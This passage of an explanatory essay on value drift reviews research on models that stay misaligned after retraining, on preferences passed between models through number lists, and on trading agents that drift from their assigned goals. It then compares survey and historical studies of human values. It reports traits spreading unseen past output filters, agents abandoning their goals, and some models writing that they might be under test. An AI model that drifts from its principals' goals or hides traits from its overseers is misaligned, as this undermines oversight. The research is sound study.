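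Part of a model's earlier character can survive retraining, as it did in the Llama model trained on financial advice. When the experimenters added the direction that represented honesty in the original model to the retrained one, the retrained model's score on a test of honesty rose from 46.2% to as much as 79.4%, compared with 56.3% for the original. However, between a fifth and a quarter of its answers to other questions were still misaligned.

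### Preferences that pass through numbers

Language models, unlike people, seem able to acquire an end from another's output even when nothing in it suggests that end. In a 2025 experiment on what they called subliminal learning, Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as cats, and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a "student", which started as a copy of the same underlying model, on the rest. After this training, the student named cats as its favourite animal more often than it had before.

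Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for this in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a fairly constant direction. The shift makes the teacher talk about cats, but it also slightly alters which numbers the teacher chooses, in ways specific to that model. A student can imitate the numbers by learning a similar shift, which makes it talk about cats too.

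They tested both halves of this account. When they removed the shift from the teacher while it was writing numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference. When they undid the corresponding shift in a trained student, more than half of the preference disappeared. They tried 16 animals. For four, including frogs and giraffes, adding the teacher's shift to an untrained model never produced the preference, and students didn't learn it from numbers either.

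Copying works best between copies of one model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how much less effective it is between different ones. They counted how many students favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every student in a comparison group, whose teacher had no such preference:

| Teacher and student | Students that beat the whole comparison group | Median gain among those students |
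| --- | --- | --- |
| Same small model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same design, different starting parameters and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same family, different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

Many of the students that copied most from a different model had trained so long that they had also become worse at predicting ordinary text. In a separate experiment, the student wrote the text and learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next word. Transfer was more consistent and took less training. Those probabilities cover the names of animals even when no animal appears in the text, so they can pass on the preference more directly. Removing animal names from the calculation greatly reduced the effect.

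Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only when they used LoRA, and not when they trained all of a model's parameters. LoRA uses less compute because it leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small correction to them. Tang and colleagues did find subliminal learning with full training, though in a much smaller model, so "artifact" is probably too strong as a general description.

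Nief and colleagues also found that the preference depended heavily on context. Qwen2.5-7B, the model they used, normally has a system prompt that identifies it as Qwen. One student was trained under this prompt on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. It mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about animals, compared with 8.9% for the original model. With an empty system prompt, the figure was 12.9%. For some animals, switching off the learned correction only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

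This resembles the habitual runner who stops running after moving to another town. A preference that mostly disappears when one familiar word is missing looks more like a response to that word than a terminal value.

### What the student copies

A student model that names cats more often may have copied its teacher's love of cats, or it may only have become more likely to mention them. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) compared these explanations by training students on numbers from teachers that hated something, then counting how often the students named that thing as one they loved or as their favourite.

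| What the teacher loved or hated | Students of a teacher that loved it | Students of a teacher that hated it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cats | 42% | 39% |
| Owls | 9% | 0% |
| Crimson | 65% | 3% |

Students of the cat-hating teacher came to say they loved cats almost as often as students of the cat-loving one did, whereas the original model named cats 8% of the time. The cat-hater's students had evidently copied the subject without the attitude. The attitude did matter for owls and crimson, where students of hostile teachers rarely chose either, though they still gave "owl" or "crimson" a higher probability than the original model did.

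The copying can also be imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models often take on not only the teacher's trait but also related ones. Nief and colleagues found that students of wolf-loving teachers often chose wolverines, and some students of dragonfly-loving teachers chose bees.

Copying can continue over many generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers that the owl-preferring model generated. They trained another fresh copy on that student's numbers, and repeated this for ten generations in three separate lines. The first teachers named owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, so each generation after the first kept about 90% of the previous one's rate on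 average. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

When Vo and colleagues removed the usual system prompt, students in the tenth generation never named owls. But their internal activity was still shifted in roughly the same direction as the teachers', and adding this shift to the original model made it name owls in 18.9% of answers, even with no system prompt. So a student can carry something from its teacher that its answers in one setting don't reveal. Vo and colleagues showed that this shift can make a model name owls, but not that a student that never names them has a preference for them.

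The experiment also selected among teachers by accident. Eight teachers had learned to prefer owls in nearly the same way, and all named owls every time, but the share of their number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. One teacher answered mostly in words, so few of its outputs passed, and its line lost the preference. In a variation with a more powerful training method, two teachers mentioned owls in most of their number lists. The filter discarded those lists, and the two teachers' students hardly mentioned owls. Filtering out every visible sign of a trait can therefore favour teachers that pass it on without showing it in their outputs.

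Selection and copying could thus change the stated preferences of a population of models without anyone intending it. These experiments don't establish that they can change terminal values, because a student model can state a preference for owls without giving anything up. A harder test would give the student a task in which it could look at pictures of owls only by working more slowly or less well, and compare it with a student trained on an ordinary model's numbers.

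### What written reasoning can show about motive

Unlike rats and maze programs, language models can write out their reasoning before they act, which is an advantage for research on motives. Arike and colleagues nonetheless measured drift by the models' trades, because a model's account of its motives may not match what produced its behaviour.

When asked at the end of the simulation what goal they were following, the models gave answers that matched their trades quite well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which hardly drifted, never stated the wrong goal, and GPT-4o mini, which drifted most, stated it in a large majority of runs. The models could often describe what they were doing, but the result doesn't show why they could, because a model could have inferred its goal from the record of its own trades, as any reader of the conversation could.

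Menon and colleagues also found that a model's conduct can differ from its stated goals. Several newer models identified the right goal after taking over a drifting history but still didn't pursue it properly. The influence of earlier examples and confusion about the budget are at least as likely to explain this as weakness of will or a hidden motive, which such behavior might suggest in a person.

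Reading a model's output can help researchers find beliefs that might explain its behaviour. After reading the models' output, Menon and colleagues suspected that the ambiguous instruction about the budget was affecting the models' behaviour, and they confirmed this for GPT-5-mini by rewriting the instruction. Some models also wrote that they might be in a test. A model that believes this might follow whichever instruction it thinks the testers care about, and researchers could not tell this from its trades alone.

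Written reasoning may also affect what a model does later. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a history written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued its own, perhaps because Sonnet had kept restating the original goal. The differences were usually too small to rule out chance. If the effect is real, written reasoning sometimes helps produce the behaviour rather than only explaining it afterwards.

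Written reasoning is unlikely to explain some changes. A student model that came to like owls by training on lists of numbers never encountered a reason to like them. If asked why it likes owls, it may mention their large eyes or silent flight, but neither played any part in its training.

An experimenter can still use such an explanation, because a reason usually presents one thing as a means to another, and that link can be tested. Suppose a model that is supposed to be cutting emissions keeps its oil shares and writes that the fund needs them to pay pensions. The fund's owners could tell it that they have already covered the pensions. If it then sells the shares, they were probably a means, as it wrote. If it keeps them and gives another reason, the experimenter can remove that reason too. A model that kept the shares after every reason had been removed might have come to value profit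 for its own sake, or it might be repeating what it had done in every earlier quarter. To tell which, the experimenter would have to give it a new job with no record of its old trades.

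## Historical comparisons: values that outlived the conditions they served

Emigration can give a family something close to a new life with no record of the old one, which no experimenter can give a person. A woman born in Chicago to parents from a farming village may never have seen the family's fields, and she lives with Chicago's laws, wages and schools. If she holds a view that helped her great-grandparents run their farm, that view has outlived the conditions it served.

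Economists study families like hers to run the closest available equivalent of a devaluation test on a whole culture. They look for a value that was useful to people's ancestors but no longer benefits the descendants, and check whether the descendants still hold it. The children of immigrants are especially informative because they grow up with the same markets, institutions and laws but have different ancestors. If their values vary with how their ancestors lived, their present surroundings are unlikely to be the reason.

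Unlike experiments on rats, this design can't assign groups to conditions at random, so groups whose ancestors farmed differently also differed in much else. It also can't ensure that the old value no longer brings any benefit, since a traditional opinion may be useless at work but still please a father. Its advantage is that a woman who has never touched a plough can't be acting from a habit left over from ploughing, while a rat that keeps pressing a lever may be acting from its own old habit.

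*Persistence a critical review* (2023) examines whether differences between groups last for generations, whether historical data can identify their cause, and whether culture transmits them. Drift also raises the question of whether parents pass on an end or only a belief about means.

### The plough and women's work

In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup traced differences in gender roles to ways of farming. Ploughing takes strength, whether to pull the plough or to control the animal that pulls it, and is hard to combine with looking after small children. People who farmed with hoes and digging sticks had less reason to divide the work by sex. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested whether societies that used the plough came to see the home as a woman's natural place, and whether their descendants kept that view after they left farming.

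Their historical data came from the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of 1,265 ethnic groups as they were before industrialisation. They scored each group from 1, where only men farmed, to 5, where only women did. Groups with the plough scored 0.88 points lower than otherwise similar groups without it. The team then matched 7,612 present-day languages to these groups to estimate how many people in each country have ancestors who ploughed.

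| Comparison | Outcome | Difference between full plough ancestry and none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Countries | Women in the labour force | 12.4 percentage points lower |
| Districts of the same country | Women in the labour force | 0.2 points lower, easily chance |
| Ethnic groups in the same district, in eight countries | Women in the labour force | 4.0 points lower |
| Daughters of immigrants in the same US state | Women in the labour force | 4.3 to 6.2 points lower |
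| Children of immigrants in the same European country | Agreement that men should have more right to scarce jobs | 7.0 to 9.4 points higher |

All these comparisons adjust for the ancestors' climate, land, animals, settlements and political organisation. Those involving immigrants' children also adjust for things like age, education and the current income of the parents' country. Alesina and colleagues suspect that the result for districts is weak because they inferred a woman's ancestry from where she lives. In census data that recorded ethnicity, participation was clearly lower in six of the eight countries.

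The gap linked to the plough among daughters of immigrants in the United States is 35 to 50 per cent of the gap between countries, and the proportion is similar in the European data. Alesina and colleagues treat this as a rough estimate of how much of the plough's effect works through values that parents pass on, and attribute the rest to laws, markets and institutions. The estimate could be too low, because children who grow up among people with other values may lose part of what their parents taught them.

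Either way, ancestral plough use accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation between countries in women's participation. In the United States, participation among women aged 35 to 44 rose from 25 to 46 per cent between 1950 and 1970, a bigger change than the whole gap in the table.

### An inherited end or an inherited belief

Terminal values are hard to identify from these survey answers. Alesina and colleagues also asked whether people agreed that men make better political leaders than women, and found that plough ancestry predicted agreement even within countries. But that is an opinion about who governs well, and someone could hold it while wanting the same things from a government as people who reject it. The statement about scarce jobs is closer to a value, though a person might agree with it only because he assumes men have families to support.

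Alesina and colleagues' theory doesn't require people to have acquired new terminal values. It describes cultural beliefs as rules of thumb, which people use because working out the best action every time would take too much effort. A woman who stays at home because her mother taught her that children suffer when mothers work is following such a rule for her children's sake. Good evidence that children do just as well could change her mind, but it would not sway a woman who thought that wives belong at home whatever the effect on children. None of the surveys distinguishes between these two reasons for staying at home.

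Participation in the labour force is better evidence of a woman's values than a stated opinion, because a woman who stays out of it gives up wages. But she may stay at home to keep the peace with a husband who holds the old value as an end. When the team classified married women in the United States by their husbands' parents instead of their own, plough ancestry still predicted participation 4.5 to 6.5 percentage points lower. This result may also reflect the wife's upbringing, because people often marry within their own group.

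Neighbours can reward the old value as well. Alesina and colleagues acknowledge that immigrants who live near others from the same country may recreate some of its informal institutions. A stricter test would be to study women who live far from any such community, have married outside it and whose parents have died. If plough ancestry still predicted their choices, approval from family or neighbours would be a poor explanation for those choices.

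Immigrants are also not a random sample of the people they left behind. This selection could produce the gap by itself only if it worked differently in plough countries and hoe countries, because a tendency for all emigrants to be unusually modern, for example, would affect both groups. But it could easily change the size of the gap. If the most traditional families in plough countries were the least likely to leave, the immigrant comparison would understate what families there pass on.

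### Whether the plough did it

Societies that already thought women should stay at home may have been more likely to adopt the plough. To account for this, Alesina and colleagues used differences in land suitability. Ploughs are more useful for wheat, barley and rye than for sorghum and millet, and groups whose land suited the first three crops were more likely to plough. Estimates based on these differences put the gap in women's participation at 21.6 points instead of 12.4.

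That method works only if the crops affected women's roles through the plough alone, which the team say "cannot be taken for granted". In their own data, land suited to sorghum and millet had no clear effect on whether a group ploughed, yet countries whose people descend from groups on such land have far more women in the labour force. Something besides the plough probably connects those crops with women's work.

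Later checks have mostly supported the basic correlation. The entry *On the Origins of Gender Roles* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one reanalysis, by Baiardi and Naghi (2024), which used machine learning and found an even larger effect on women's participation. Vu (2025), in *Revisiting the ancient origins of gender inequality*, found that plough ancestry does not predict men's participation, so the correlation for women doesn't just reflect economies where fewer people work. He also found that folk tales in countries with more plough ancestry more often show men as dominant and women as domestic. This fits the idea that families passed on a view of women, but it can't show whether the plough or the view came first.

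A more general statistical criticism is that neighbouring countries resemble one another in many ways, so any two things that vary smoothly across a map are likely to correlate. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) simulated 250 towns with two unrelated characteristics. A common test that ignores this smoothness found a strong relationship in 38 per cent of the simulations, when it should have found one in about 5 per cent. Alesina and colleagues used a test of that kind to compare countries.

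The problem is widespread. Kelly (2020), in *Understanding Persistence*, lists the plough result among well-known claims that history has lasting effects. When Kelly added simple controls for geographical trends to 25 studies of this type, the effects typically fell by more than half. With a stricter method, Conley and Kelly found that only 2 of 30 leading results remained significant at the usual 5 per cent level. They stress that they are not trying to disprove any single study, and that an uncertain effect may still be real. Vu, however, used a different method to allow for similarity between neighbouring countries, and the plough result held.

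Studying immigrants' children who live in the same place does not isolate the effect of the plough. If daughters of immigrants from one part of the world work less, the cause could be their ancestors' use of the plough or anything else that families from that region share.

### Herders and honour

In the University of Michigan's *English cavaliers responsible for Southern predisposition to violence*, the psychologist Richard Nisbett explains that thieves can take a herder's entire wealth overnight, so herders cultivated a tough image and quarrelled in public to warn others not to trifle with them. He believes that white men in the American South inherited this sensitivity to insult, partly from Scottish and Irish settlers who had kept herds.

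A reputation for revenge is a means of deterring thieves, but, as with the retaliating agent in Omohundro's talk, it may work best for someone who wants revenge for its own sake. If a stolen sheep is worth 10 and chasing the thief costs 30, thieves have reason to fear only a herder who would chase them even at a loss. So evidence that honour is still useful doesn't show that people value it only as a means. But such evidence makes honour harder to use in a devaluation test, which requires a place where honour is no longer useful.

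A university campus might be a place where a value has outlived the conditions it served. *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, 1996) reports three experiments with white male students at the University of Michigan who had grown up in the North or the South. An accomplice bumped into the students and insulted them. Northerners were relatively unaffected. Southerners were more likely to think the insult had damaged their masculine reputation, showed larger rises in cortisol and testosterone, and behaved more aggressively afterwards.

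None of these students had a herd to protect. Southerners worried about their reputation, but they may have wanted a good reputation for the sake of something else, such as respect from other students. They don't seem to have wanted aggression for its own sake, since southerners who had not been provoked were, if anything, politer than northerners. The hormone results show that the insult upset them, but not why. Reputation would be a much weaker explanation if a southerner still accepted a loss to answer an insult that nobody else would ever hear about.

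The students grew up in different places, so the comparison also lacks the main strength of the immigrant design, which is that it can separate what parents teach their children from what the children learn at school or in the street. Southerners who choose a northern university may be unusual too, though one might expect them to be less attached to southern ways than those who stay.

Grosjean (2014), in *A History of Violence*, came closer to separating ancestry from surroundings. She found that places where more Scots-Irish people settled in the eighteenth century have more homicides today, especially by white offenders. The relationship holds only in the South and, more generally, where institutions were historically weak. An earlier version of the study found no similar relationship for settlers of other origins or for other crimes. It also found a stronger effect in counties that had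 many pigs and sheep in the nineteenth century.

We would expect this pattern if honour were a means. Where courts could protect property, a fierce reputation was worth less, and the settlers' descendants seem to have stopped valuing it. Grosjean interprets the culture of honour as an adaptation to weak institutions. But an end could have faded in the same places. A rat also stops liking a light after it has led to nothing for long enough, and parents may stop teaching a value that gets their sons into trouble. After two centuries, the record can look the same whether people gradually lost an end or promptly abandoned a means.

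Ancestry is probably not the whole explanation even in the South. In the 147 areas where Grosjean had 1790 settlement data, Scots-Irish people made up 7 per cent of the population on average and never more than 33 per cent. For such a small group to affect homicide rates long afterwards, its neighbours would probably have had to copy it, and an earlier version of Grosjean's paper concludes that other white settlers did. This copying looks like cultural transmission, but settlers could have copied toughness because they saw that it worked.

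In *Herding, Warfare, and a Culture of Honor*, Cao, Enke and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to the whole world. They combined ethnographic records and folklore with surveys and conflict data, and found that descendants of herders suffer more frequent and more severe conflict and say they are more willing to take revenge. A revised version of the study adds that these conflicts are more likely to have retaliation as a motive.

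These findings make it more plausible that herding encourages a morality of revenge, but they are weaker evidence that this morality outlives herding. Some descendants of herders presumably still keep animals, and some live where the state gives them little protection. Revenge may be as useful to them as it was to their ancestors. Herding peoples are also concentrated in certain parts of the world, so Conley and Kelly's warning about maps is relevant here too.

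### Ancestors who could rely on the past

Grosjean's results suggest that the same value can last in one place and fade in another. In 2021 Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn, who also worked on the plough study, proposed a general reason for such differences. Customs that served one generation are likely to serve the next if conditions stay the same. Where conditions keep changing, people do better to work things out for themselves, even though that takes effort.

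A toy version shows how strong the effect could be. Say that living in a way that suits present conditions is worth 1. A person can copy someone from the previous generation for free, or find out what suits present conditions at a cost of 0.2. With probability p, conditions change between generations and all the old ways become wrong. If almost everyone copied, customs would soon be out of date and thinking would pay. If almost everyone thought, copying would usually give the right answer without the cost. For p up to 0.2, the two do equally well when the share of people who think for themselves is

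4p/(1 − p)

When the environment has a 5 per cent chance of changing in each generation, 21 per cent of people think for themselves and the rest follow custom. The share who think for themselves rises to 71 per cent when the chance is 15 per cent. At 20 per cent, following custom no longer benefits anyone.

To test their theory, Giuliano and Nunn measured how much the climate varied across 20-year generations from 500 to 1900. Vu reports that they found customs have lasted better among people whose ancestors had a stable climate. This held between countries and between people of different ancestry in the same country.

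Attachment to tradition could itself be a value that has outlived its conditions. Following custom helped earlier generations get a decent harvest, but their descendants may now live somewhere with a very different climate and economy. If the descendants followed custom only because they thought it a reliable guide, they should follow it less once they see how different their surroundings are. Those who keep following it may value tradition for itself, may never have checked whether it still works, or may want to stay close to family who care about it.

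The theory also predicts that the plough's influence on views about women's work should fade faster among families from variable climates. Vu first tested this by adding the climate measure to Alesina and colleagues' data on immigrants' children. The results were in the predicted direction but too imprecise to rule out chance, and the estimates of the plough's effect also became much less precise. In a larger survey covering more countries of origin, he did find that plough ancestry had a weaker effect among children of immigrants whose ancestors had lived in variable climates.

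This partly explains when values follow the environment, though climate is a near-ideal example of something that varies smoothly across a map. The theory describes averages and allows for abrupt exceptions. Giuliano and Nunn mention Peri, a village on the island of Manus, where people gave up old norms within a generation of contact with Europeans.

### Energy and values

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the historian Ian Morris argued that the way people get their energy largely determines how they can organise their societies, and that over time they come to hold values that suit that organisation. Foragers, who hunt and gather, tend to favour equality and tolerate a lot of violence. Farming peoples accept steep hierarchies, including the authority of men over women, and tolerate less violence. People who rely on fossil fuels reject most hierarchies and tolerate very little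 violence.

Even if Morris is right about this pattern, it doesn't show that people's ends changed. A peasant might defer to his landlord because he wants security for his family. His great-granddaughter, who wants the same thing, might get it by joining a trade union and voting. Populations also replaced one another. Where farmers drove foragers off the land, the values of the region changed even if no forager adopted the farmers' values.

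Morris thought that some concerns, such as fairness and avoiding harm, have a biological basis and appear in every society, but that people's way of life shapes how they interpret them. On that description, farmers and factory workers share an end and disagree about what it requires. One could equally say that the farmer wants each person to keep to his proper place and the factory worker wants equal treatment, which would make their ends different. Mill's "happiness" raised the same difficulty. The name given to an end matters less if researchers ask what people would give up for it. For example, a peasant who would rather be poor under a lord than prosperous without one values hierarchy for more than the security it brings.

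The philosopher Christine Korsgaard replied in the same book. She distinguished the values a society happens to hold, which she called positive values, from real moral values. She pointed out that people who hold a positive value believe it really is right. A farmer who thinks his king rules by divine right obeys for that reason, not to support agriculture. If he became convinced that divine right was only a way of supporting agriculture, he could hardly go on believing in it.

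Her point shows that a value's function doesn't establish people's motives for holding it. Even if deference was useful to farming societies, farmers may have valued it for itself, or as a means to something else, such as pleasing God. In the second case, losing their faith would change their politics but not their other goals. Hanson, who blames much modern value change on cultural drift, asked people to rank 16 possible causes of that change in polls for Overcoming Bias' *Why Modernist Value Changes?* The top answer was that traditional values had depended on supernatural beliefs that many people came to doubt.

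Korsgaard also suggested that people may have some grasp of real moral values which their circumstances distort. If so, the move from hierarchy to equality was partly the correction of a mistake. The farmer and the factory worker would both have wanted to do what was right, but the farmer would have been wrong about what that was. Such a correction is neither a new means nor, in any simple sense, a new end. This explanation also depends on there being a moral truth, and Morris's kind of evidence can't settle whether there is one.

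A researcher could learn more from people who lived through such a change than from records of harvests, folk tales and homicides, which don't include people's own accounts of their values. Someone who left a farm for a factory at thirty could say whether she still thought daughters should obey their fathers, and whether she would think so even if obedience brought the family nothing.

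## Surveys and panel studies: changed people or replaced people

Survey researchers have asked hundreds of thousands of people whether children should learn obedience. The standard questionnaires don't include a follow-up question about whether people would still want obedience if it did their children no good. Without one, a change in the answers could reflect a change in either goals or means. The answers could also change without anyone changing their mind, if the people who gave the old answers die and people with different views replace them.

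### What the questionnaires measure

In 1973 the American social psychologist Milton Rokeach published a survey with separate lists of "terminal" and "instrumental" values, 18 of each. People ranked the values in each list by their importance as guiding principles in their lives. The terminal list included happiness, freedom, salvation, family security and a comfortable life. The instrumental list included honesty, ambition, cleanliness, courage and obedience.

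Despite the labels, these lists don't separate ends from means. Rokeach called a value terminal if it was a state to reach and instrumental if it was a way of behaving. But a man might want a comfortable life only so that his grandchildren will visit, and refuse to lie even when lying would get him everything else he wants. For him, comfort is a means and honesty is an end, the reverse of Rokeach's labels.

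Ranking can also make values appear to change when they haven't. If war breaks out and a woman moves "a world at peace" from seventh place to first, six other values each drop a place, though she may want them as much as before. Keith Gibbins and Iain Walker also questioned whether two people who rank the same word mean the same thing by it.

Most researchers now prefer psychologist Shalom Schwartz's framework, according to *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*. People rate how important various values are to them, and researchers combine the ratings into ten broad values, such as security, tradition, achievement and hedonism. Schwartz arranged these in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. *The structure of intraindividual value change* reports four studies in which a rise in one value came with slight rises in compatible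 values and falls in conflicting ones. The ratings don't measure why a value matters to someone.

Since 1981, World Values Survey teams have interviewed representative samples of adults in about a hundred countries, in seven waves. They ask, for example, whether divorce is ever justifiable and which qualities children should learn. They interview different people in each wave, so the results can show that a country's answers changed but not that any individual's did.

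### Rich Western countries and the rest

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart used surveys of this kind to argue that economic security changes what people value. He thought that people care most about whatever is scarce, and that adults' priorities largely reflect the conditions they grew up in. People who grew up poor therefore emphasise obedience and material security, while people who grew up in comfort emphasise self-expression and personal freedom. Morris's account of energy and values is similar but covers thousands of years rather than decades.

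Scarcity can change what people choose without changing their ends. A man with little food and plenty of free time will give up time for food, and may do the opposite once he is rich. The claim about upbringing is harder to reconcile with constant ends. If two equally rich neighbours rank safety and freedom differently because one went hungry as a child, their present circumstances can't explain the difference. But the two may still have the same ends if the one who went hungry thinks hard times are more likely to return.

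If security has the same effect everywhere, countries should become more alike as they grow rich. A 2024 study in *Nature Communications* tested this using the answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to 40 questions between 1981 and 2022. Countries moved further apart on 27 of the questions. The variation between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on the importance of obedience in children. Most of this divergence happened in the earlier survey waves.

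Rich Western countries account for much of the divergence. In each country's first survey, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis chose obedience as an important quality for children. In the most recent surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. Wealth can't be the whole explanation. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada, but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Over roughly the same period, the share of people who wanted children to learn responsibility rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong but fell slightly in Canada.

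These figures count against the idea that wealth pushes every country towards the same values. They are compatible with constant goals, since Canadians and people in Hong Kong may have wanted different things all along and used their new wealth to pursue them. In *World Value Drift*, Hanson, who worries about cultural drift, called the divergence "mildly good news" for the diversity of values, though he thought there was still far too little of it.

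The researchers also checked whether the divergence arose only because new countries had joined the survey, and found that it still appeared among 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Changes in which countries were surveyed therefore cannot explain it, but changes in the makeup of each country's population still could.

### Ten points without a change of mind

In 1972, over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the long-running General Social Survey dropped the question. Some supporters must have changed their minds and others must have died, but the percentages don't show how many fell into each group.

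A population's opinions can shift through replacement alone. For example, a town might have 1,000 adults in five age groups of 200. Over fifteen years, everyone in the oldest group dies and 200 young people reach adulthood, but nobody changes their opinion on whether children should learn obedience.

| Age group | In favour at the first survey | In favour fifteen years later |
| --- | --- | --- |
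| Oldest at the first survey | 70% | (died) |
| Second oldest | 60% | 60% |
| Middle | 50% | 50% |
| Second youngest | 40% | 40% |
| Youngest at the first survey | 30% | 30% |
| New adults | (children) | 20% |
| Whole town | 50% | 40% |

Support falls by ten points, although every adult who was there for both surveys gave the same answer twice. If the population stays the same size and a share s of it remains throughout, the change in the average is

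s × (average change among those who stay) + (1 − s) × (average of newcomers − average of those who left)

Here that is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (20 − 70), or −10. If the second survey had found a fall of 15 points, the people who stayed would have had to drop by 6.25 points on average.

A composition effect is compatible with the environment influencing people's ends. The new adults may differ from the oldest group because they grew up in a richer or safer town. If so, the environment led children to form different ends without changing the ends of any adult.

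### Following the same people

A panel study avoids this problem by interviewing the same people repeatedly, but it has to distinguish lasting change from careless answers and passing moods. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used the General Social Survey's panels from 2006 to 2014, in which adults answered the same questions three times over four years. They predicted each person's third answer, y₃, from the first two:

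E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

Here α is a constant, β measures how consistently people answer, and φ is the weight on the more recent answer. Suppose a man answers 2 and then 4 on a five-point scale. If he has a settled opinion and both answers varied randomly around it, the best guess for his third answer is about 3, and φ is 0.5. If he changed his mind between the two answers, the best guess is 4, and φ is 1.

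For most of the 183 questions, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and for 75 of the 183 Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change. One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews, and 147 of these gave the new answer again in the third. If all 257 had been answering at random, about 129 would have done so. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, under 1% of the sample, had changed their minds for good.

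That count is probably too low, because some people who really changed would be among the 129. If 37 had changed for good and the other 220 were equally likely to keep the new answer or go back, 37 + 110 = 147 would have kept it. That is still only 1.6% of the sample, but if 1.6% of people changed every two years, more than a quarter would change at least once in forty years.

The exceptions included all six questions about gay rights, on which individuals showed lasting change at a time when leading politicians were changing their positions too. American opinion on marijuana also shifted considerably, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute most of the recent shift to younger people replacing older ones. On some other questions, only people under about thirty showed lasting change.

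If an event moved everyone's answers by the same amount, the constant α would absorb the change and φ would not reflect it, a weakness that matters especially for studying value drift. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) used a different method that could detect such shifts. Counting each question in each panel as a separate case, the evidence favoured settled opinions in 71% of 536 cases and lasting change in 16%. A model with no change in either individuals or the average fitted 83.4% of the cases acceptably.

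Four years may be too short to detect much change. In *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, Lersch (2023) analysed 428 measures from panels in five countries, some of which had run for decades. He found lasting individual change on 297 of them, but it averaged only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues argue that the two sides largely agree about the facts. On average across 609 survey questions, lasting change accounted for less than a tenth of the stable and lasting differences in people's answers. Temporary fluctuations were more than four times as large as lasting change.

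Nearly all these panels follow adults, so they would miss ends that people acquire as children. A stable answer may also reflect a lasting belief about means rather than a lasting end. For example, a woman may say for thirty years that children should obey because she has believed throughout that obedience keeps them safe.

### Age, generation and the times

Even following the same people doesn't fully separate the possible causes of value change. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people over 12 years. The generations differed clearly, and Millennials valued hedonism more than any other generation did. Millennials' values also changed the most, while the oldest generation's didn't change at all. Overall, security and self-direction became more important, and power and stimulation less so.

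In *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024) used the same Dutch panel and found few differences between generations. They also found that economic growth and unemployment affected how people rated values.

Part of this disagreement may be unavoidable, because a person's age is the current year minus their year of birth. Suppose everyone in a panel rates security 0.1 points higher each year. Ageing may add the 0.1, or changing conditions may add 0.1 a year for everyone while each later year of birth lowers the rating by 0.1. Both explanations predict the same rating for every person in every year, so researchers have to choose between them on other grounds, such as evidence that a particular recession frightened people of all ages.

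### People whose surroundings changed

Most adults in a panel live in much the same surroundings throughout, so their values may be stable only because nothing prompted them to change. People who emigrate or train for a new profession are a better test, although they usually choose their new surroundings.

In *Value stability and change during self-chosen life transitions* (2014), Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues compared two explanations of why people's values fit their new lives. People may choose a life that suits their existing values, or their values may change to suit the life they chose. The team surveyed police trainees in England before training and nine months later. According to *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, the trainees seemed mainly to have chosen a career that suited their values. Across the team's three studies, value change was most evident among migrants, whose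 lives had changed in the most ways.

That change may not last. *The New State That We Are Building*, an article on authoritarian attitudes, describes two studies that followed migrants and found changes in their values. One surveyed the migrants again after two years and found that their values had returned to pre-move levels. A new end that disappears within two years isn't value drift. The early answers may instead have reflected the strain of settling in, such as greater concern about safety in a strange city.

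Behaviour may also change before values do. In *Aggression and personal values in immigrant adolescents*, young immigrants who reported more aggressive behaviour gave more importance to power and achievement later on, but their values didn't predict later aggression. They may have first pursued power and achievement to cope, then come to want them for their own sake. Or they may have inferred their values from their own behaviour, as a language model can infer its goal from a record of its trades.

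Even very large changes on a questionnaire can be hard to interpret. *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife* followed middle-aged adults for nine years and found correlations of only 0.13 to 0.23 between their earlier and later answers, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their position relative to the others. The changes followed no trend and were unrelated to events in people's lives. An unreliable questionnaire could produce the same result, because random errors also lower the correlation.

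### Why an answer can change

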